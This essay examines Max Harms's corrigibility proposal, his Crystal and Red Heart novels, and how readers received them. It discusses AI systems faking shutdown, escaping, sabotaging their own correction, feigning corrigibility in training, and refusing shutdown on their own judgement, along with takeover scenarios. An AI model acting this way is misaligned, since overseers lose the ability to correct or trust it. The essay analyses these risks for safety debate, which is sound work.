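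6. Developers will miss the target, but a near miss may be good enough. A mostly corrigible AI that is not yet too powerful would let people find its remaining faults and might help them, so each version could be better than the last. Harms calls this region of possible goals an attractor basin. With most other goals, an AI would try to stay as it was.

*0. CAST*, the overview of Harms's series on corrigibility, warns that training an AI to be corrigible as one of several desirable properties is probably a bad idea. He therefore wouldn't settle for adding corrigibility as one more sibling in Socrates's mind. That sibling would want the scientists to be able to repair Socrates, but the others would still have reasons to stop them.

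AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Harms asks how a model should choose when these aims conflict. He would derive all three from corrigibility. In his view, a corrigible AI tells its principal what they need to know without waiting for the right question, and it checks with them before taking any high-stakes action. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned that Anthropic's constitution for its models includes some such principles among many other concerns, Harms called the constitution "corrigibility-adjacent" but not CAST.

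### Objections and replies

Wiblin asked why a partly corrigible AI wouldn't sabotage attempts to make it more corrigible. Harms agreed that it would have a reason to. His example was an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and cares 1 per cent about making paperclips. Escaping would help it make paperclips but go against its corrigibility, and he admitted that nobody knows which motive would prevail. This is the most serious weakness in the sixth step, because the remaining goal gives the AI a reason to remove its own corrigibility. Harms considers the plan extremely dangerous and would prefer that nobody build such a machine for now.

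An AI might also learn to act corrigible during training. Harms accepts this, and says developers should reward what the AI does in realistic situations and distrust what it says about itself. Myrodyn's test supports him, since Safety can imitate Sacrifice's answers, but Body gives the siblings away when the mug flies across the room. Harms also suggests a benchmark that asks models how they would behave in a range of imagined situations. This could show that a model understood corrigibility, but it has the same weakness, because Safety would probably score well on it.

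Others doubt that corrigibility is simple enough to train. An AI has to inform its principal without manipulating them, but telling them anything changes what they think, and it can steer them without lying by choosing which facts to mention. Harms regards manipulation as the hardest problem in understanding corrigibility. He has also suggested testing whether the idea is as natural as he believes by explaining it briefly to many ordinary people and asking what a corrigible agent would do in various cases. He would count wide disagreement in their answers as evidence against his view.

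According to Harms, Paul Christiano, whose earlier writing described the same attractor basin, expected AI systems to become corrigible more or less by default. Harms replies that training a model to solve hard problems also teaches it to preserve itself and gather resources, which works against corrigibility. He says Yudkowsky objects to telling an AI that it may be misaligned and should think hard about its situation. Harms grants that there is a trade-off, because CAST needs an AI that knows what it is and keeps looking for its own mistakes.

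Experiments could settle some of this, but essentially no empirical work on CAST had followed the essays, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview he recorded on 19 October 2025. Harms has since written about flaws in his own proposal, including its brittleness.

### An order to shut down

Harms uses one case to distinguish corrigibility from obedience. A principal orders an AI to shut down so that he can modify it, but he doesn't know that a spy in the server room is waiting to tamper with the AI. An obedient AI would just shut down, while a corrigible AI would warn him about the spy before shutting down.

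Face, who wants human esteem, would probably give the warning too, since it would make her look loyal and gain her time. She might invent a spy if there weren't one. Then she would look for a way to seem to obey, as she does on Mars, where the technicians' shutdown happens only on their screen. She might really shut down if she expected the principal to admire her obedience and restart her within the hour, so he would learn very little from it.

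Heart would ask how the shutdown would affect people. If she thought the spy planned to turn her into a weapon, and the principal ignored her warning, she might refuse to shut down. She could be right, and her refusal could save lives. But if she had misjudged the spy, or if Myrodyn had made a mistake when he wrote down human values, she would refuse just as sincerely, and the principal would lose his chance to correct her.

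The corrigible AI leaves the decision to the principal even if he makes a bad one. If he dismisses the warning, it shuts down and the spy gets in. A Heart with sound judgement would do better here. CAST accepts the worse outcome because developers can't yet tell in advance whether a caring machine has sound judgement, and they would need the off switch most if its judgement were poor.

### *Red Heart*

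The case assumes that the principal deserves to be in charge. Wiblin suggested that CAST could produce an amoral superintelligence that followed any instruction, however abhorrent. Harms agreed that this was worth worrying about. A corrigible AI does not weigh right and wrong for itself, and if bad people control it, it will help them do bad things.

Harms pointed out that the principal doesn't have to be the person typing. A company could be the principal and tell its AI to serve customers. If a customer asked for help with a biological weapon, the AI would refuse, because the weapon might kill the people the AI works for. The AI should also be suspicious of a message that merely claims to come from its principal. These safeguards protect the principal from other people, but they would not stop the principal from using the AI to harm others. Harms leaves open whether the principal should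 be one person, a committee or perhaps all of humanity. If it were all of humanity, the AI could not distinguish its principal from its customers.

His novel *Red Heart*, published in November 2025, centres on this problem. In its alternate present, the Chinese government became convinced in the late 2010s that human-level AI was achievable, and started a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it first. The project's main AI follows the CAST design, so corrigibility is its only goal, and its principals are Chinese. An American spy infiltrates the project to report on it and perhaps sabotage the AI.

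Harms wrote the book partly to work out what such an AI would be like and partly to introduce readers to the idea. He first set the story in an American project with a Chinese spy. He found that dull, because it was full of the sort of people he meets every day in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he made the project Chinese and the spy American. The change also makes it harder to overlook the question of whom the AI should obey. An American reader who would trust an obedient machine taking orders from people in California may be frightened of the same machine taking orders from people in China.

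Harms wrote the novel partly as a criticism of arms races, but that fear could easily become an argument for building an American machine faster, and he worries that some readers will come away wanting a race. He calls it "incredibly stupid" to race to build such a machine because someone worse might build it first. He doesn't believe that China has a secret project on this scale, and he admits that he sacrificed realism by making its government so concerned about AI safety.

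The spy in *Red Heart* also complicates the server room example, in which the AI rightly reports an intruder who is a bad actor. The spy is the novel's protagonist, but a corrigible AI that discovered him would have the same reason to warn its principal.

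## What readers made of the novels

Harms argues in his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* that stories often change minds more powerfully than non-fiction does, and *Crystal Society* is one of his examples. He published the essay in November 2025, on the day *Red Heart* came out. Readers had been reviewing *Crystal Society* for almost ten years by then. Most reviewers write about what they enjoyed or what made them give up, and a few say the book changed how they think.

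### From LessWrong to *Red Heart*

Discussion began on LessWrong in the last week of January 2016, when someone recommended the novel in a thread for short items and linked to a review by Brienne Yudkowsky. One person replied that the review had scared them a bit and that they disliked the novel's home page, but supposed they would have to read the book. They accused the page of short-sighted populist economics, presumably because the blurb blames automation for mass unemployment.

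A separate post on 26 January repeated the blurb and drew 21 comments, hardly any of them about the novel. Commenters argued about whether it deserved its own post and whether the poster was trying to look good.

The first recommendation compared the book to *Inside Out* (2015), the Pixar film in which the emotions in a girl's head share control of her. Kaj Sotala made the same comparison on Goodreads on 28 January, and other readers have repeated it, sometimes as a criticism. Ajam, who gave up early, called the novel an *Inside Out* knockoff with extra teenage angst. Harms probably didn't copy the film, since he had started writing the year before it came out. He now uses the comparison himself, and told 80,000 Hours it was his elevator pitch.

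People also heard the novel on the Methods of Rationality Podcast, named after *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a Harry who studies magic scientifically. According to a Goodreads reviewer named Max, the podcast recorded the first two-thirds of *Crystal Society*. He wrote in October 2019 that he preferred the recording to reading the book himself.

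*Red Heart* brought the trilogy a little new attention. Lunt, in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, counted one Goodreads review of the new novel and 81 of *Crystal Society*, and called both books hidden gems. Lunt treats the obscurity of the Crystal series as evidence against the idea that good work rises to the top. That argument will persuade only readers who already think the series is good, and a simpler explanation is that Harms barely promoted it.

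In a reply to a comment on his essay, Harms says that he "slammed" the Crystal novels out with very little effort. He put more effort into *Red Heart* and approached several literary agents. Few were interested, and most gave no reason. One said that a white man writing about China would struggle to find a publisher and would probably need a Chinese co-author. Even if all went well, she thought, the book might not reach shops until 2027. Harms published it himself and still depends on readers recommending it.

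### The ratings

In March 2026 the two Goodreads pages showed these ratings:

| | Five stars | Four | Three | Two | One | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crystal Society* (18 March) | 323 | 316 | 129 | 33 | 14 | 815 | 4.11 |
| *Crystal Mentality* (15 March) | 124 | 126 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 300 | 4.22 |

Nearly four-fifths of the people who rated the first book gave it four or five stars. But many of them were likely to enjoy it, since they had chosen a novel narrated by an AI, usually read a good part of it, and then taken the trouble to rate it. Eric Herboso admits in his review that he has a weakness for hard science fiction, the kind that tries to get the science right. Another reviewer, Bria, lists seven ways to make her love a book, including frequent references to her in-group's favourite memes, and concludes that she never stood a chance. The book was also free, which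 may have lowered the average rating by attracting people who would not have paid for a book like this and were quicker to dislike it.

The ratings are therefore decent evidence that people who like the premise usually like the book. They don't show what most novel readers would think of it, or whether a real AI would behave like Face.

The higher average for the second book is misleading too. Someone who gave *Crystal Society* one star is unlikely to read its 554-page sequel. Without the 47 one- and two-star ratings, the first book's average would be 4.25, slightly above the sequel's. The loss of dissatisfied readers could explain the whole difference, even if everyone who read both books thought the second was slightly worse.

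Of the 22 reviews on the page for *Crystal Mentality*, at least six compare it unfavourably with the first book. One reader missed the earlier book's charm and found this one a bit bloodthirsty. Panashe M., however, thought it much more consistent than the first, and Tony called it vastly better, mainly because Face narrates her own intelligence explosion, a period in which a mind rapidly becomes more capable by improving itself.

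The third book seems to have been less popular. In September 2020 a reader who had enjoyed the second was tempted to read it despite its "subpar reviews". Sebastian, who read all three, said that the first had built a new world in his mind and the others only told him what happened there. He had to know how it ended but wouldn't read them again.

### A strong beginning

Readers most often said that *Crystal Society* starts better than it continues. On Goodreads, Sotala gave the first half five stars and the second half three. Daniel Grey gave the first half four and a half stars and the second half two, and he read the first half in a day but needed almost a month for the rest. ConciseAlan thought the first third was fantastic and that the book got worse from there. In an online discussion about rationalist fiction, someone called the opening extremely good and gripping, but stopped reading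 some time after the AI escaped.

Sotala blamed the shift away from the politics inside the android's mind, which had fascinated him. He thought the later part had some definite highlights but was no longer very different from many other science fiction plots. Petar Stoykov, reviewing the book in Bulgarian, also preferred the early chapters to the action that followed, because the siblings' quarrels reminded him of how people reach decisions.

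Another reader, Karl, says that putting many minds in one body has the same effect as setting the Harry Potter books at Hogwarts. Readers love the school because all the characters they like live there, and a writer can easily bring any two of them together.

This may explain why the escape weakens the novel so much. In the laboratory, the siblings share one body and deal with a few scientists, so even a question to Naresh can start an argument among them. Once they have money, helpers and a network connection, they can pursue their own projects without meeting. Readers also lose the clear sense of the siblings' limits that they had in Rome, where even sending an email is a serious problem.

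Hadas Sloin, who gave the book five stars, also criticizes the pacing, saying that nothing much happens for a long time, then something huge happens, and then everything is still again. She thought the nameless, the aliens, came out of nowhere near the end, although she found Harms's portrayal of them brilliant. Grey wanted to know how they were connected with the crystal, but the ending annoyed him so much that he resigned himself to never finding out. He might have done better to continue, since Tony says that the next book, *Crystal Mentality*, explains the crystal's origin satisfactorily. But after more than 550 pages, a reader may reasonably want some answers before starting another book as long.

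Readers disagree about the beginning. Christopher Galias nearly gave up after a quarter of the book, but thought the next half was the best part. Senzanom, writing in April 2016, complained that Harms wastes much of the first hundred pages explaining the world, with the excuse that the narrator knows nothing about it. The narrator's ignorance also produces some of the passages readers like most. One of the four passages on the *Crystal Society Quotes* page is Face's account of humour, in which she says that she finds nothing funny but can still use jokes as a tool. She supposes that laughter evolved because it helped small groups of human ancestors work together.

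### Length, people and sex

A reader named Chris was bored by the pages on web protocols and thought a decent editor could have cut the first book to 250 pages. Another, who reviewed *Crystal Mentality* in November 2025, found that it dragged even more than the first because Harms keeps explaining ideas he has already established, and felt that he respected his audience less than before. Many readers had no trouble with the length. One lost sleep because they couldn't put the first book down, and another finished the second in three nights.

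Complaints about the human characters are more serious, because Face's whole Purpose is to understand humans. Maja, a Goodreads reviewer, said that many of the people are one-dimensional and that Harms is right to write as an AI because he is better at it. Another reader, in January 2020, thought the AI chapters were brilliant but found everything involving humans painfully embarrassing.

Zephyr gets the most criticism. robotowilliam, who read the first book in 2018 and again in 2021, gave it three stars because characters like her take up so much of it. He also hated the clipped English that many of them speak. His complaints match those on A Very Literary Wiki almost exactly, and a Goodreads reviewer named William read the sequel at about the same times, so all three reviewers are probably the same person. A different reviewer of *Crystal Mentality* found Zephyr uninteresting, and Sloin,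 who had liked her more in the first book, grew tired of her repeated crises of faith in the android.

Other readers disagree about the human cast. Herboso thought every character felt distinct and alive. The June 2021 reviewer could easily tell the scientists apart and was delighted by a genetically engineered daughter. The same reviewer found the character Avram a bit one-note, but added that some real people are like that too.

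Readers also disagree about the sex. Grey objected to incestuous brothers and a lesbian relationship between a human and the robot, which he thought made the second half read like strange fan fiction of the first. Bria included hot robot sex in her list of things that make her love a book. The June 2021 reviewer, who had read no other android sex scenes, called this one the best they had ever read.

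Maja objects less to the subject than to the sweeping claims about people that come with it, such as that all friendships naturally turn into sexual relationships. She thinks this is false and that the book presents it as fact. One could defend Harms by pointing out that Face is the narrator and learned much of what she first knew about people from pornography. This defense works where another character corrects her, as the scientists do after her remark to Marco, but elsewhere a reader can't tell whether the mistake is Face's or Harms's.

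Some readers of *Crystal Society* thought the siblings were too human. In her review of *Crystal Mentality*, Sloin was disappointed that the android had become much less human. She accepted that this was a natural and logical development for an AI, but thought it made the main character less compelling. Harms can't easily please both kinds of reader. If Face's mind grows as fast as the story requires, she ought to become harder to understand, and readers who enjoyed the first book because they could identify with her will lose some of what they liked.

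### "Not bloody stupid"

The novels' best-known admirer is Yudkowsky. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin quoted him as saying that the series belongs to "a very tiny subset of AI stories that are not bloody stupid", and asked Harms what Yudkowsky had meant. Harms said that writers have usually made their robots cold and logical to contrast with the human characters, and have paid little attention to how a real machine might behave. He gave C-3PO, the fussy robot in *Star Wars*, as an example of a bad depiction of AI, and said that anyone who talks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, will find it far from cold and logical.

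Yudkowsky's remark praises the series highly relative to other AI fiction, but it sets a low standard. He is also far from neutral, since he and Harms work at the same institute and share most of their views about AI. A story that follows those views will seem more intelligent to him than one that ignores them.

People outside MIRI have also praised the realism. Herboso had feared that the AI would be either a human in disguise or an incomprehensible monster, and was surprised that it was neither. He wrote that one might expect the author to be an AI researcher, which Harms later became. Sloin calls the novel the most realistic AI story she has read. As a neuroscientist, she may be better able to judge how a mind could be divided, but nobody in 2016 had a machine like Socrates to compare the portrayal with.

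Harms has since set a higher standard for fiction about AI. He writes in his 2025 essay that almost no fiction is grounded in the AI technology that now exists, and that in most recent stories the AI still behaves like an odd human. When he began writing about AI, a computer that could hold a conversation was science fiction. He does not exempt his earlier novels, and he doubts that even *Red Heart* is the great AI novel he would like someone to write.

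Harms calls his work rationalist fiction, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he defines this more strictly than as clever characters solving puzzles. A writer may choose an interesting starting situation, but must then work out what would really happen, without bending events to improve the plot. By this rule, the alien crystal in *Crystal Society* is a fair premise. Carelessness by the scientists that exists only to let the siblings escape would break the rule, so Sotala's complaint about the unnoticed web traffic is more damaging here than it would be for an ordinary thriller. Senzanom similarly complains that characters change suddenly and perhaps illogically.

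In the online discussion mentioned earlier, one reader was tired of rationalist stories in which the hero wins by exploiting a magic system that happens to suit people who are good at exploiting rules. Another suggested *Crystal Society* as one of the few science fiction examples from Yudkowsky's circle, because a writer who has to respect the real world cannot invent such convenient rules. Harms did invent the rules by which the siblings trade strength, but they use real web protocols to get a message out.

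### Claims of influence

Harms told 80,000 Hours that a decent number of people say they got into AI safety because they read his work. In his essay, he writes that several people in the field have credited *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risks of AI and changing their lives. Both accounts come from Harms himself, and he gives no names or numbers.

At least one reader has given a first-hand account, commenting under the essay that the trilogy was a major reason they became concerned about AI safety. The books helped them understand a few important concepts, mainly the difference between quantitative intelligence, which means doing the same kind of thinking as us but faster, and qualitative intelligence, which means having thoughts we could not have at any speed. This led the commenter to Nick Bostrom's work. Harms replied that it was lovely to find yet another person who had benefited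 from his stories.

The account is believable because it is specific about which idea the reader took from the books and what they read next. But the comment appears beneath an essay about the power of fiction, where readers unmoved by the novels had little reason to write. The reader also describes becoming concerned, not changing career. And someone who enjoys long novels about AI might have found Bostrom without Harms's help. Harms raises this possibility about himself. He grew up reading *Dune* and became a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will carry people beyond their present limits, but he admits that an inborn disposition might explain both.

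Reviewers on Goodreads mention smaller effects. A reviewer named Max said, probably jokingly, that the story inspired him to become a brilliant, super-wealthy philanthropist who steers humanity through adversity. The June 2021 reviewer reports changing their mind, but about a school of therapy rather than AI.

The evidence for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is better. Harms names three AI researchers, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász, who have cited it as central to their involvement in reducing existential risk. A LessWrong moderator added that at a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, the organisers of a game wanted questions that would split the group in half. The first question that did so was whether people were there because of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. But Harms doubts that the story did more for the movement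 than Yudkowsky's essays. He came to the field himself through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he sees no clear tendency towards either the story or the essays when other people tell him how they got involved.

### What a story can teach

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky criticised people who reason about AI from films such as *The Terminator* and treat invented events as though someone had observed them. Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, replied in 2010 that fiction can offer insight even though it offers little evidence. A story may show readers a possibility that is new to them, or a consequence of something they already believed, but they still have to find out by other means whether the idea is true.

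One commenter took an idea from the Crystal novels and then went on to Bostrom for the argument behind it. By contrast, a reviewer of *Crystal Mentality* in January 2025 called the book a functional model of what an artificial general intelligence might be like, and said readers could learn a lot from it about changes under way in AI laboratories. The reviewer also claimed that real laboratories have far less security than the android had to overcome. This may be true, but the laboratory in the novel is imaginary, so the story isn't evidence about security in real ones.

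Harms gives five reasons why fiction persuades:

- People find detailed accounts more believable than general ones.
- They are less defensive, because they don't regard a novelist as an opponent. Harms could write sympathetic Chinese communists in *Red Heart* without having to refute them.
- A good story holds their attention. He has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development races out of control, and would never have read a technical paper half as long.
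- A writer can set awkward questions aside. Whether today's models really want power or are only playing a role is a hard question, but a novelist can simply decide the answer and explore what follows.
- Feelings and jokes spread more easily than statistics.

Harms says that all of these, except perhaps the second, help false ideas as much as true ones. He once wrongly told an important person at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel a few years earlier and had forgotten that it was made up. He worries most about such mistakes in psychology and economics, where readers are less likely to notice them. Maja's complaint about friendship is a good example from his own work.

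The first reason is that stories encourage a well-known error. In one experiment, psychologists described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, each detail added to a story makes it feel more real but reduces the chance that it is exactly right. If a story depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11 per cent.

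Harms agreed, talking to 80,000 Hours, that any particular story of an AI takeover is almost certainly wrong. But he thinks that anyone who spots a flaw in such a story should fix it and see whether the story still ends badly. If there were a hundred mutually exclusive ways for an AI to take control, each with a 0.3 per cent chance, the total chance would be 30 per cent, and ruling one out would lower it only to 29.7 per cent.

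This is a good answer to a critic who refutes one scenario and then stops worrying. It works less well against an objection that applies to many scenarios at once, such as a safeguard that would stop most of them. It also requires a reason to believe that the other ninety-nine stories are possible and would end the same way. That reason has to come from an argument about how AI systems behave, because a novelist can invent as many stories as he likes.

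Wiblin also asked whether fiction might persuade people too well, since a reader who spends ten hours in an invented world could come away believing false things. Harms replied that any conversation carries this risk, and that he wants sceptical readers who think hard about the problem, whatever they conclude. The comparison is weak because a reader can't interrupt a novel to challenge a bad argument, as a friend could in conversation. Harms gives a better answer in his essay, where he says writers should draw attention to their own uncertainty. They can raise a question and encourage readers to think about it before the plot answers it.

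Several people who replied to the essay thought that he had, if anything, understated the power of fiction. One pointed out that Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, had ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion*. Another had vaguely known that factory farming was bad, but *Okja*, a film about a giant pig-like animal, made them look into it and change how they acted. These examples show that a story can affect a decision, but not how often this happens, because people don't remember every film that had no effect on them.

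One commenter thought fiction persuades best when it doesn't seem to be trying, and contrasted Soviet propaganda films with American entertainment that spread its makers' outlook without preaching. The commenter added that a fun adventure is hard to write, and much harder if it must also teach endocrinology. *Crystal Society* has this problem in the chapters on web protocols, where readers need the technical detail to follow the siblings' reasoning but may not enjoy it.

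In another reply, a commenter drew on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that people extend moral concern to others mainly through stories. The commenter suggested that films such as *WALL-E* prepare audiences to regard robots as persons, and that this could be a mistake while there are good reasons not to build robots that want to go on living. The commenter thought that stories about the danger are needed now. *Crystal Society* is such a story, but David Thomas still hoped, as he read it, that the machine would escape.
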